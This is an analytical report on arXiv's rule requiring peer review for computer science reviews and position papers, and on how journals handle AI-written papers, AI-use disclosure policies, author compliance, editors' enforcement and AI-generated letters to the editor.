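Frontiers could ask for independent data because the papers it was worried about contained data, but arXiv needed a different rule for papers without any. On 31 October 2025, it announced in a blog post titled *Attention Authors* that review articles and position papers in computer science must first be "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer review". Authors have to send proof of acceptance, and according to The Decoder, arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

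The rule covers only those two formats. 404 Media initially suggested that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science paper still under review, but later corrected its story. Authors can still post ordinary research papers before peer review, which is arXiv's main purpose.

arXiv's post, as 404 Media quotes it, says that the server receives hundreds of review articles every month, that LLMs make them easy to produce on demand, and that many are "little more than annotated bibliographies". HKUST Library, a university library in Hong Kong, quotes a further passage saying that submissions have risen in every subject, but most sharply in computer science. arXiv wants its volunteer moderators to spend their time on research papers instead.

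arXiv also says this policy isn't new, because it never officially accepted reviews or position papers and only let moderators make exceptions. Its page *Policies for specific content types* partly supports this. The page lists opinion pieces among the things arXiv typically refuses. Review articles are on neither the refused list nor the accepted one, though the page does allow book chapters that are "current reviews" of interest to researchers. Going by estimates from Elazar and Antoniak, moderators were letting through about a thousand computer science reviews and position papers a month in 2025. With exceptions that frequent, authors will reasonably assume that arXiv accepts such papers, and Elazar and Antoniak call the announcement a de facto change.

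A contact at arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that an automatic filter flags likely reviews based on their titles and abstracts, then a human moderator decides. Elazar and Antoniak tried to get submission data but couldn't, so they couldn't tell how many papers moderators turn away.

arXiv said its other sections might adopt the same practice if they saw a similar rise. As of early December 2026, none appears to have done so. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has gone some way in the same direction. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to take pressure off its moderators. SocArXiv's *AI policy* now lets authors use LLMs to search the literature and organise ideas if the paper also reports original research. A pure literature review produced with the same help wouldn't qualify.

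### Authors who post several surveys a month

Shortly before arXiv's announcement, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) described much the same problem in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*. (In computer science, a survey is a review article. A DDoS attack sends a website so many requests that its real users can't get through.) The team collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number posted rose every year, and faster from about 2022.

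They also counted "abnormal authors", people who posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators. The number of these authors rose too, and the rise sped up slightly in 2022. Some had little or no earlier work in the field they were reviewing, like the letter writers who found flaws in papers on dozens of subjects. LLM use is an obvious explanation for one or two people posting at least four surveys in a month, but the count was already rising before ChatGPT. It would also rise somewhat whenever people post more surveys, because more authors would exceed the three-survey threshold.

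The evidence that AI wrote these surveys is weaker. Lin and colleagues ran the papers through an open-source detector and found that the average score jumped after 2022. Some open-source detectors performed very poorly in Jabarian and Imas's audit, so the level of the scores doesn't mean much. The jump is harder to dismiss, because a detector that mistook academic prose for AI text should have done so in 2020 too.

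Selecting papers by title also brings in papers that aren't surveys of the literature. A computer science paper about product reviews, peer review or a survey of programmers could match. The method misses surveys whose titles don't contain the search terms, and most position papers.

Lin and colleagues also compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that any two shared, on average, around 60–70% of their references. They suspect that the authors were relying on the same model, since an LLM tends to cite the same prominent papers whenever someone asks about a topic. That could well be right, but good surveys of a narrow topic should also cite much the same papers. Lin and colleagues give no figure for surveys written before ChatGPT, so it's hard to know whether that much overlap is unusual.

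The overlap between reviews is better evidence of redundancy, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Lin and colleagues found more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, posted within about a month. They also describe several surveys of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition model, that all divided the field into similar sections. Someone who has read one of these probably learns very little from the next.

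### Why most AI-written papers aren't reviews

Elazar and Antoniak checked arXiv's reasoning with better data. They sampled up to 500 papers a month from each of four fields from 2020 to 2025, 124,461 in total. An LLM used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as a review or not, counting position papers as reviews, as arXiv's rule does. To test the classification, two researchers labelled 200 computer science papers by hand. On the 140 they held back for the final test, the LLM found 91% of the reviews, and 93% of the papers it classified as reviews were reviews.

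They then estimated AI use twice, once with the alpha method, corrected for false positives, and once by running Pangram on individual abstracts.

| Computer science papers on arXiv | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number posted in 2023 | 7,276 | 69,182 |
| Estimated number posted in 2025 | 12,133 | 141,775 |
| AI share in 2023, alpha method | 12.9% | 6.2% |
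| AI share in 2025, alpha method | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| AI share in 2023, Pangram | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| AI share in 2025, Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |

Both methods show that reviews are more likely than other papers to be AI-written, and that the rate is rising fast for every kind of paper. The Pangram figure for reviews is uncertain because Elazar and Antoniak ran the tool on only 100 computer science abstracts a month to save money. Roughly 95 of the 2025 abstracts were from reviews, based on the estimated share of reviews, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The figure also includes abstracts that Pangram labelled only "possibly AI".

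An AI-written abstract doesn't mean an AI-written paper, either. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged 59% of the ordinary papers and 51% of the reviews. The 2025 rates drop to 26% for reviews and 16% for other papers on this stricter test. (These are probably underestimates, because the test left out papers with a human-written abstract and an AI-written body.)

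Reviews have a higher rate of AI writing than other papers, but they make up a small part of the AI-written total because there are so few of them. In 2025, arXiv posted nearly 12 times as many other computer science papers as reviews. The AI rate among reviews was a little under twice as high, so there should be about six times as many AI-written papers that aren't reviews. Elazar and Antoniak put the numbers at 26,801 non-reviews and 4,783 reviews, a ratio of 5.6. Their percentages would instead give about 33,000 and 5,250, but the ratio hardly changes. The alpha method gives a ratio of nearly eight.

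Their counts also suggest that reviews weren't driving the flood. From 2023 to 2025, the number of reviews and position papers rose by 67%, while the number of other papers more than doubled. Reviews fell from 9.5% of computer science papers to 7.9%. arXiv's rule can't explain much of that fall, since it applied only for the last two months of 2025, and the share had already slipped to 9.2% in 2024.

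All of this concerns papers that arXiv posted. Moderators may have been rejecting more and more bad reviews, so submissions could have risen much faster than postings. Elazar and Antoniak don't have arXiv's submission figures, so arXiv may have good reasons, not visible to outsiders, for its rule.

### Is arXiv's rule a good one?

The rule can't keep many AI-written papers off arXiv. If moderators had refused every computer science review and position paper in 2025, they would still have posted about 85% of the AI-written papers. More than half of the reviews they refused would have had no AI flag. The refusals would also have reduced volume only modestly, because 12,133 papers is about a quarter of the growth in computer science papers between 2024 and 2025.

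Moderators' workload kept growing after the rule. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions across all subjects in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv has since turned to measures that also apply to research papers, including a cap on submissions per author and, according to CERN Courier (2026), one-year suspensions for authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper.

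The rule also affects some areas far more than others. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society are reviews or position papers, compared with 23.4% in Software Engineering, 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision. By topic, about 60% of papers on safety research and about a third of those on education fall under the rule.

Elazar and Antoniak warn of cuts of 50% in Computers and Society, but that is close to a worst case. Papers that pass peer review can still be posted later. The Decoder reports that research on the social effects of technology is unaffected. The actual cut will depend heavily on how moderators treat papers that mix an argument with some evidence, which are common in that area. Like the LLM that sorted the papers, moderators will have to assign each one to a single category.

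Computers and Society also had the highest share of AI-written papers, at 20.2%, compared with 7.0% in Computer Vision. Across the ten areas studied, those with a higher share of reviews tended to have a higher share of AI text. The correlation was 0.89, but it falls to about 0.64 without Computers and Society. So the rule has the most effect roughly where AI writing is most common, which makes its unevenness easier to defend.

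Elazar and Antoniak correctly note that, on the numbers alone, arXiv would save more moderator time by banning papers that aren't reviews, but a server that refused research would have no purpose. Wrongly rejecting a research paper may also keep a new result from readers for months, whereas wrongly rejecting the sixth survey of the Model Context Protocol probably does readers very little harm, since they can use the other five or ask an LLM for an up-to-date summary.

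The rule is also easy to apply. Moderators only need to recognise a review and look for proof of acceptance, instead of deciding whether it contains any real discussion or only lists papers, which takes some reading and some knowledge of the field. They also don't have to decide whether an AI wrote the text, so they won't falsely accuse anyone of using one. These seem like good reasons for the rule, and they would still hold if reviews had no more AI text than other papers.

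The case for arXiv's rule is weaker for position papers. A survey that appears a year late can be updated, but an argument about a decision people are making this month may be useless by then. Lin and colleagues' own article is a position paper, so under the rule a conference or journal would have had to accept it before arXiv posted it. There is also less evidence against position papers. Lin and colleagues' keywords mostly miss them, and Elazar and Antoniak count them together with reviews, so neither study shows how many position papers are AI-written or whether their number has grown unusually fast.

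Avasthi (2026) criticises the rule, arguing that supporters of open science are building journals by accident because they add filters whenever AI makes them nervous. Kuhle similarly objects that arXiv is adopting the filter of the review process that preprints are meant to bypass. In Kuhle's model, an AI summarises what most papers say about a yes-or-no question. Some authors work independently and are right with probability q. Others copy their answer from the same AI, so they are all wrong when it is wrong. Even then, most papers are still right as long as the copied share is below 1 − 1/(2q), which is 37.5% if q is 80%.

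If an AI also referees the papers and accepts only a fraction r of those that disagree with it, the limit becomes 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)). When r is one half, the limit drops to about 17%, because the AI has rejected many of the papers that would have corrected the error. An open preprint server keeps those papers available.

This is a good argument for leaving research papers alone, as arXiv's rule does. It is weaker for reviews, because a survey that repeats other people's findings isn't an independent vote, and 50 surveys of the same ten experiments contain no more evidence than one. It applies better to position papers, which people often write to disagree with the consensus. But Kuhle's result also depends on referees rejecting dissent, which human reviewers may do more or less often than the imagined AI.

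Requiring peer review also moves the work of screening papers from arXiv to journals. A moderator who spends ten minutes on a bad survey can now send it to a journal, where an editor may have to find two reviewers. Most peer reviewers are volunteers, as arXiv's moderators are, and they were already in short supply.

Authors can also post elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their reviews and position papers there, with a DOI. Researchers also seem to have posted elsewhere after another arXiv restriction. arXiv stopped accepting an institutional email address as sufficient for first-time authors, in mathematics in December 2025 and in all subjects from 21 January 2026, so many now need an established author to vouch for them. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, estimates that this reduced the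 number of new authors by about 13%. In fields where people have few co-authors, such as economics and quantitative biology, nearly half of the expected new authors did not appear. A comparison with bioRxiv, the biology server, suggests that researchers mostly posted elsewhere and didn't stop writing.

Extending the review rule beyond computer science would probably achieve little for now. Elazar and Antoniak estimate, using Pangram, that about 160 reviews in mathematics and 240 in physics were AI-written in 2025. Moderators in those subjects can presumably handle a few a week.

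### Journals had too many reviews before ChatGPT

arXiv now directs reviews to journals, which already had many of them. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, classified almost 17 million journal articles published from 2000 to 2024 by type. Over that period, the yearly number of ordinary research papers grew 2.6-fold, narrative reviews 4.4-fold, meta-analyses 29-fold and systematic reviews 40-fold. In medicine, reviews of all kinds made up almost 7% of papers over the period, about twice the average across fields.

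LLMs can't have caused most of this. Hoffmann and colleagues found that systematic reviews in PubMed had already increased about 20-fold between 2000 and 2019, while PubMed as a whole grew 2.6-fold, in a study that Smyth and Cunningham cite. In 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis complained that researchers had repeated some meta-analyses more than 20 times. An occasional repeat is useful, because new trials come out and the first team may have made mistakes. But 20 teams that pool the same trials will mostly get the same answer.

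Reviews were attractive to write because they tend to be cited more than ordinary papers. To compare papers from different fields and years, Smyth and Cunningham divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The median ordinary paper scores 0.44, below the average of 1, because a few highly cited papers pull the average up. The median narrative review scores 0.66 and the median systematic review 0.90, about twice the ordinary paper's score.

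That reward has shrunk for the formats that grew fastest. The median meta-analysis scored 1.40 in 2000–2009 and 0.81 in 2015–2024. Systematic reviews fell from 1.04 to 0.86, while narrative reviews rose from 0.60 to 0.69. Smyth and Cunningham blame saturation, and note that the decline began around 2010, when teams began using software such as Covidence and Rayyan to screen papers for systematic reviews. The timing fits, but they don't test whether reviews made with the software did worse, and growing career pressure could have produced a similar glut.

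If they are right about the cause, narrative reviews may be next. Earlier software was little help with these because an author still had to turn the reading into an argument, which an LLM can do. LLMs can also do much of a systematic review. Smyth and Cunningham cite Christian Cao and colleagues, who report using LLMs to reproduce 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful systematic reviews, in two days. Cao's team estimates that the same work would take one person 12 years. Even if reviews produced this way were accurate, there could still be far too many of them.

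The same data contain a faint sign of AI use in reviews. Smyth and Cunningham counted how often 300 words typical of AI writing appeared in abstracts from 2024, and subtracted the usual frequency for each field in 2020. Among the quarter of papers in each field with the highest scores, the median was 1.07 extra AI words per 100 words for narrative reviews, 0.97 for ordinary papers, 0.93 for systematic reviews and 0.68 for meta-analyses. The gap between narrative reviews and ordinary papers is one word in a thousand, or about one word in every four or five abstracts.

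Even that gap may not be due to AI. Smyth and Cunningham used one 2020 baseline for each field and didn't separate reviews from other papers. The alpha method's many false positives on older reviews suggest that review authors used some of these words more often all along. A separate baseline for reviews would show how much of the difference is new. The order of the formats makes sense, though, because narrative reviews are almost all prose, while the abstract of a meta-analysis consists largely of numbers and methods.

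None of these figures shows whether LLMs have made the number of journal reviews grow faster. The data end in 2024, and many reviews published that year were probably started before their authors used LLMs much. The growth rates also cover the whole 24 years. A better test would compare the growth of narrative reviews since 2023 with their earlier growth, and with that of research papers in the same journals. Journals' counts of submitted reviews would be even more useful.

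Neurosurgical Review is still the clearest case of a flood of commentaries. The detector study that found more AI text in medical commentaries than in original research is less useful here because it covered only invited commentaries.

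## Do rules that require authors to disclose AI use work?

Most journals let authors write with AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. These disclosure rules have spread quickly since 2023, but few authors who use AI seem to follow them, and people who mass-produce letters have the least reason to. The rules give editors grounds to punish authors who lie about using AI, but editors rarely seem to do so.

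### What authors have to declare

ICMJE, the committee of medical journal editors, added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* states that journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI. Authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the manuscript. They can't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't be responsible for the work, and they must check its output. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that they should name the tool and say what they used it for. COPE's *Generative AI Policy* also rules out AI authors, partly because software can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

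Publishers mostly agree on AI authorship and disclosure. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites a tracker of 50 publisher and society policies from late 2026. Of these, 46 rule out AI authorship and 45 require disclosure.

Publishers disagree about whether authors should disclose AI help with language. Springer Nature's earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* told authors that they didn't need to declare "AI assisted copy editing", but its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says they should, in a declaration at the end of the paper. Elsevier still exempts basic checks of grammar and spelling, according to *AI Policies in Academic Publishing*, a June 2026 guide from the software company thesify.

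Springer Nature changed its rule in August 2026 as part of a new framework, which Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in September. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts AI uses into three levels of risk:

| Level | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Polishing the language, suggesting a structure | Permitted |
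| Amber | Extensive writing support, comparing results with the literature, contributing to a critique | Permitted if a person checks the output and the author discloses the use |
| Red | Inventing citations, presenting AI-generated conclusions as human work | Not permitted |

Neither ICMJE nor Springer Nature sets a separate AI rule for letters or commentaries. Suppose a doctor asks an LLM to find weaknesses in a published trial, checks the best one against the paper and submits it as a letter. On Springer Nature's scale, this use seems to be amber if the doctor declares it and red if not, because the AI supplied the letter's main argument. In a research paper, the same help might affect only a paragraph of the discussion.

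Some editors would reject the doctor's letter either way. De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship*, surveyed 53 editors of anaesthesia and pain journals, or their delegates, over three rounds to find rules that most of them supported. The editors agreed that authors shouldn't have an LLM draft a whole manuscript or even a section, and that humans must interpret the results. A critical letter is nearly all interpretation, so its author could use an LLM for little more than language editing. The editors wouldn't require authors to disclose spelling and punctuation checks on single words or short sentences.

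### How many authors comply

The best data on compliance come from the American Association for Cancer Research, which can compare what authors declared with what a detector found. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, analysed 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten of the association's journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector wrongly flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT, or 0.22%. It flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024.

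The association required authors to disclose AI use, but Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, relays a Nature report that fewer than a quarter of those who used it did so. The association also checked 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025 and flagged AI text in 36% of abstracts, but only 9% of submissions came with a declaration of AI use. That is roughly 2,580 flagged manuscripts and 650 declarations. Even if every declaration came with a flagged abstract, more than 1,900 flagged manuscripts had no declaration. At the earlier error rate, false positives would explain only about 16 of those.

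The detector couldn't tell generated text from translated or edited text, so some of these authors may have used AI only to correct their English and not thought it worth mentioning.

General medical journals get even fewer declarations. JAMA Network has required authors to answer questions about AI since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog's repost of news about two research letters, reports that authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of submissions to JAMA Network journals and 5.7% of submissions to BMJ journals. At JAMA Network, 68% of the declared uses were for correcting or refining language. This may be the most common use, or authors may just find it easier to admit than other uses.

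Disclosures in published papers are rarer still. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), since published in PNAS, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. The study estimates that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

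The 40-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide. He and Bu report disclosures in methods and acknowledgments sections, so they may have missed some statements elsewhere, such as the separate declaration that Elsevier requires before the references. Readers also never see disclosures made in cover letters or on submission forms, which may explain much of the difference between the 0.43% in published papers and the 3% to 9% in submissions. Some authors who disclosed nothing may not have needed to, since many journals exempted light editing during those years.

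### Do journals with a rule get less AI writing?

He and Bu also tested whether disclosure rules slow the growth of AI writing. They collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing and two allowed it without disclosure, so about 70% had a policy. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

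They then used the alpha method to estimate the share of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published from January 2021 to June 2025. The share grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy, with no significant difference in monthly growth. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

This is good evidence that having a policy doesn't greatly change how much AI text a journal publishes. But few of these policies were meant to reduce it. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. If every author had used AI and declared it, the rules would have worked perfectly and the growth in AI text would look the same.

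The comparison is also a weak test of whether the policies work. He and Bu don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having a policy for the whole period. Papers can take many months to get from submission to publication, so the rule didn't apply to most papers in such a journal. Journals may also have adopted policies because they were receiving more AI text, which would hide any effect the policies had. And as with the Medicare study that the JAMA letter criticised, a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

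A rule might change how people use AI without changing how many use it. He and Bu say their method can't distinguish text that AI polished from text it generated. But when Liang and colleagues developed the method, they found that proofreading with ChatGPT barely affected its estimate of AI use. If disclosure rules had persuaded many authors to write their own drafts and use AI only for proofreading, journals with rules should have shown slower growth. Heavier editing, which most of these journals allow, would still have raised the estimate.

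The disclosures are a more direct test of the rules. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals. Unless journals without a policy published much more than 30% of the papers in the full-text sample, authors were hardly more likely to disclose when a journal had one. This result is very uncertain because it rests on only 76 disclosures.

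The journals that added a disclosure rule during 2025 would allow a better test. Researchers could measure how much the rate of AI disclosure changed at those journals after the rule was added, and compare that with the change over the same period at journals whose rules stayed the same. He and Bu write that their results don't necessarily mean the policies are ineffective, which is more cautious than their title.

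The cancer association has some before-and-after data on reviewers, whom it banned outright from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviewers' comments fell by more than half that quarter, although the counts they give, 46 and 34, amount to a fall of only about 26%. They also report that detections then started rising again, so the effect of the ban didn't last.

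### The letter to PRiMER

PRiMER, the primary care education journal, had a disclosure rule when it received its suspicious letter in the summer of 2025. The letter's authors attested that they hadn't used generative AI to create the content, but three detectors (QuillBot, GPTZero and ZeroGPT) flagged much of its text as AI-generated.

That suggests the statement was false but doesn't prove it. Matsubara wrote a letter unaided, had ChatGPT edit it heavily and also got high scores. An author who had done the same could honestly believe they created the content themselves. Journals could make such statements clearer by asking separately whether an AI found the objection, wrote the draft or corrected the language.

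The strongest evidence was the authors' long record of critical letters in unrelated fields, which the editors could have looked up without PRiMER's disclosure rule. The rule was still of some use, because if the authors did have an LLM write the letter, they also made a false statement to the journal. Editors can do little about a poor letter except reject it, but they can treat a false statement as misconduct.

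Morley and colleagues worry that when such letters are published, a mistaken critique can make readers distrust a sound paper and will stay in the literature permanently. An honest AI declaration wouldn't prevent either problem, since readers would still have to work out whether the criticism was right.

### Why authors stay silent

Before Oxford updated its guidelines in September 2026, research had found that many academic authors were unsure what they had to declare, according to Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026). The rules also keep changing. A doctor who learned in the spring that Springer Nature didn't require authors to disclose AI copy editing could now break the rule without knowing it. PLOS Medicine explained its publisher's latest changes as recently as 2 December 2026, in Routledge's *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on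 the use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Other authors fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. He and Bu suggest that authors expect editors and reviewers to doubt their originality or judge their work more harshly, and cite Schilke and Reimann's research on how disclosing AI use erodes trust. The fear seems reasonable, since manuscripts with AI text at the cancer association's journals were much more likely to be rejected before review, wherever their authors worked. Those manuscripts may simply have been worse, so the rejections don't show that editors were punishing AI use, but an author deciding whether to disclose might not make that distinction.

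The anaesthesia editors tried to reassure authors by agreeing that disclosure should promote trust, "not punishment". They agreed less strongly that others shouldn't think worse of a manuscript whose authors used AI as the journal allows and disclosed it. At least 70% of voters supported that statement, but it fell short of the panel's standard for strong consensus. The statement that prohibited AI use is grounds for rejection or retraction met that standard. An author who disclosed that an LLM had drafted their letter would be admitting to prohibited use.

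Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a letter is worth 40 hours of work to its author, and that declaring AI use lowers the letter's chance of acceptance from 20% to 15%. Declaring it then loses the author an expected 0.05 × 40, or two hours. If getting caught would be as bad as losing 200 hours, the author does better by staying silent as long as the chance of getting caught is below 1%, which it probably is at most journals. Invented references are far easier to prove than AI writing, yet journals had corrected only 1.6% of the papers in which Topaz's team found them.

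Honest disclosure also disadvantages some authors more than others. In the cancer association's study, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative AI. If editors distrust manuscripts that declare AI use, they will mostly distrust honest authors who needed help with English, while people who mass-produce letters can avoid suspicion by denying that they used AI.

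### Why editors rarely act

In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) reports receiving three papers to review from reputable journals over two months and judging all three to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each paper's authors had either left the disclosure out or not fully described what the AI had done. Munger wrote to the editors about each paper, and they said they wouldn't do anything, though Munger could mention the problem in a critical review. Some added that their publishers wouldn't let them act.

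Munger recognised the AI writing by reading it, and doesn't mention running a detector. One of the papers may have been only heavily edited. But the editors apparently didn't dispute the judgement and still did nothing.

They may have had practical reasons. A detector score is weak proof of misconduct, and the US Office of Research Integrity advised in August 2026 that it shouldn't be the only basis for such a finding, according to Blake. Editors may also not be allowed to paste a suspect letter into a free detector. ICMJE tells them not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree, and Springer Nature warns that some detectors keep the texts people upload and train on them.

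Editors can instead ask authors whether they used AI. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to do this, but warns that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked. If the authors deny it, the editor has to drop the matter or start an investigation, which could take days. Rejecting a bad letter takes minutes and doesn't require an accusation, so it is usually the sensible choice for unpublished letters, although the authors can soon send another one.

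At least one chief editor has treated an unticked disclosure box as evidence that a person did the work. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a guest editor describes asking a journal's chief editor about peer reviews that looked AI-generated, and being told that they counted as genuine as long as the reviewers hadn't ticked the AI box. The guest editor stood down. If editors treat letters the same way, a disclosure rule could make it easier for a dishonest author to get published.

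On 12 November 2026, more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter that commits them to rigorous peer review and to keeping human judgement central when they use AI. Blake notes that they are still developing ways to check whether anyone keeps such promises. The commitment to peer review also does little for letters, because most journals don't send them to reviewers.

### Should journals retract papers for undisclosed AI use?

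COPE's August 2025 guidelines recommend retracting published work for misrepresentation such as undisclosed AI involvement, fraud or fictitious authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. ICMJE says only that non-disclosure may require corrective action and may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

Sivakamavalli Jeyachandran, who lost many of his commentaries in the Neurosurgical Review retractions, told Retraction Watch that retracting papers just for undisclosed AI help would blur the line between acceptable and unacceptable practice. He said journals should retract for fabricated data, plagiarism or harmful misinformation, not for "procedural oversights that do not impact the scientific record". He added that his own articles were commentaries and contained no fabricated data.

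COPE would say that hiding an AI's role misrepresents who did the work. These retractions can't have been based on COPE's guidelines, which came out months later, but the notices cite a breach of the journal's own policy. COPE's argument seems stronger for commentaries than for research. If an LLM wrote the text of a trial report, readers still have the measurements from patients. A commentary offers them only a specialist's judgement, so they have been misled if no specialist exercised any.

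Neurosurgical Review's rules at the time give Jeyachandran a better defence. The journal told authors to document LLM use but exempted AI-assisted copy editing. He says he used ChatGPT only to polish the language. If that is true, he may not have had to disclose it. The publisher concluded that an LLM had generated the text, and the number of commentaries he published in a month makes that plausible. But the notices don't include the evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

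Retraction seems justified when an LLM wrote a commentary and the authors hid it, as long as the journal explains how it knows. It seems too harsh for someone who wrote their own commentary and forgot to disclose an AI grammar check. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* includes a workflow, based on COPE's guidance, that would allow a correction for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions or involve misconduct. Forgetting to disclose a grammar check seems to meet those conditions.

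### Why arXiv punishes unchecked text instead

arXiv avoids most of these disputes because its suspensions depend on what authors failed to check. According to CERN Courier, they risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", in the words of arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and stray chatbot comments, such as one telling the author to put in the actual results. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses.

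Co-authors who agreed to be on the paper normally share responsibility for it. After the one-year suspension, an author can ask to return. In some cases arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. The magazine describes the suspensions as a way of enforcing arXiv's existing standards, not as a new rule.

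A moderator can show that a reference doesn't exist without proving who wrote the paper or how. Authors who use AI carefully are unlikely to be penalized, whether or not they disclose it. The penalty is also large enough to matter to someone who posts several papers a month, because it blocks all their papers for a year.

The rule catches only careless authors, though, and they can learn to be more careful. An author can have software check the references and remove stray comments before submitting, without checking the argument. Sigurðsson says that arXiv's tools have a short useful life, because AI systems improve and users react to its measures.

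Journals could apply the same rule to letters, and an editor could check five references in only a few minutes. An editor who did so would have caught the Intensive Care Medicine letter, because most of its references were untraceable. The letter about Chaccour's ivermectin trial would have passed because it cited real papers, and someone had to know their contents to see that they didn't support its argument.

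## How have journals changed the handling of letters, commentaries and reviews?

When a letter looks AI-written, the editors of the surgical journal Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research (CORR) ask its author for a quotation from each cited source that supports the claim in the letter. This check would probably have caught the ivermectin letter, because anyone citing a paper as evidence that ivermectin doesn't control malaria would have to find a passage that supports the claim.

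Other journals have closed sections, sent every letter to outside reviewers, or asked the criticised authors to reply. These measures take time or shut out some good critics, and most do little about an author who sends one letter to each of a hundred journals.

### Asking authors to prove that their sources support them

CORR's editors introduced the check after a sharp rise in letters. Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025) reports that CORR received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year, and that a detector flagged 21 of them. According to the editor-in-chief, Seth Leopold, the flagged letters tended not to contain useful questions and often repeated limitations stated in the original paper.

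Leopold says the check means more work for a small staff. If each of the 21 flagged letters had five references, and checking a quotation took three minutes, the editors would have spent about five hours on them in half a year. At a journal that gets 200 letters a month and flags half of them, the same check would take 25 hours a month. The actual time would probably be lower, because some authors would never answer.

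Authors who have read their sources can find quotations that support their claims in a few minutes. People who mass-produce letters can ask an LLM to find quotations, but an editor can detect an invented one by searching the source. If the LLM finds a real passage that supports the claim, the citation is still sound.

The check doesn't help with objections that need no sources, such as a complaint that a small trial has a wide confidence interval. It also applies only to flagged letters, so authors who used an LLM to correct their English are more likely to face it. Applying it to every letter would be fairer, and at CORR it would only have doubled the work.

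In the American College of Surgeons' *AI in manuscript writing*, surgical editors answering questions after a webinar say they never accuse authors on a detector score alone. They contact the authors and let them explain how they wrote the manuscript. CORR's request seems better than this open question, because the editor can check the answer to CORR's.

### Closing a section for a while

Neurosurgical Review's pause on letters and commentaries in 2024 was the bluntest response to the problem. A pause takes editors almost no work, but it can leave some papers without any published criticism. The New England Journal of Medicine, for example, accepts letters about an article for three weeks after publication. If a journal with that rule stopped taking letters for two months, nobody could submit one about articles published in the first five weeks of the pause, unless the journal extended the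 deadline.

Two journals that have restricted submissions since then didn't single out letters or reviews. In October 2025 a journal at the University of Granada closed regular submissions until April. In their notice, *NEW SUBMISSIONS CLOSED* (2025), the editors explain that they had more manuscripts than they could evaluate without excessive delays. They don't mention AI. A break like this lets editors clear a backlog, but authors can save their manuscripts for April and use an LLM to help them write more in the meantime.

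The Journal of Information Literacy (2026) instead restricted papers on one topic. It announced in September that it wouldn't currently take papers presenting AI tools or AI-literacy frameworks unless the authors showed how they had evaluated them or provided user data, because it was receiving more submissions about AI. It still wants research and critical work on AI. Like Frontiers' rule on health datasets, this lets an editor reject a paper for missing evidence without determining whether a person or AI wrote it.

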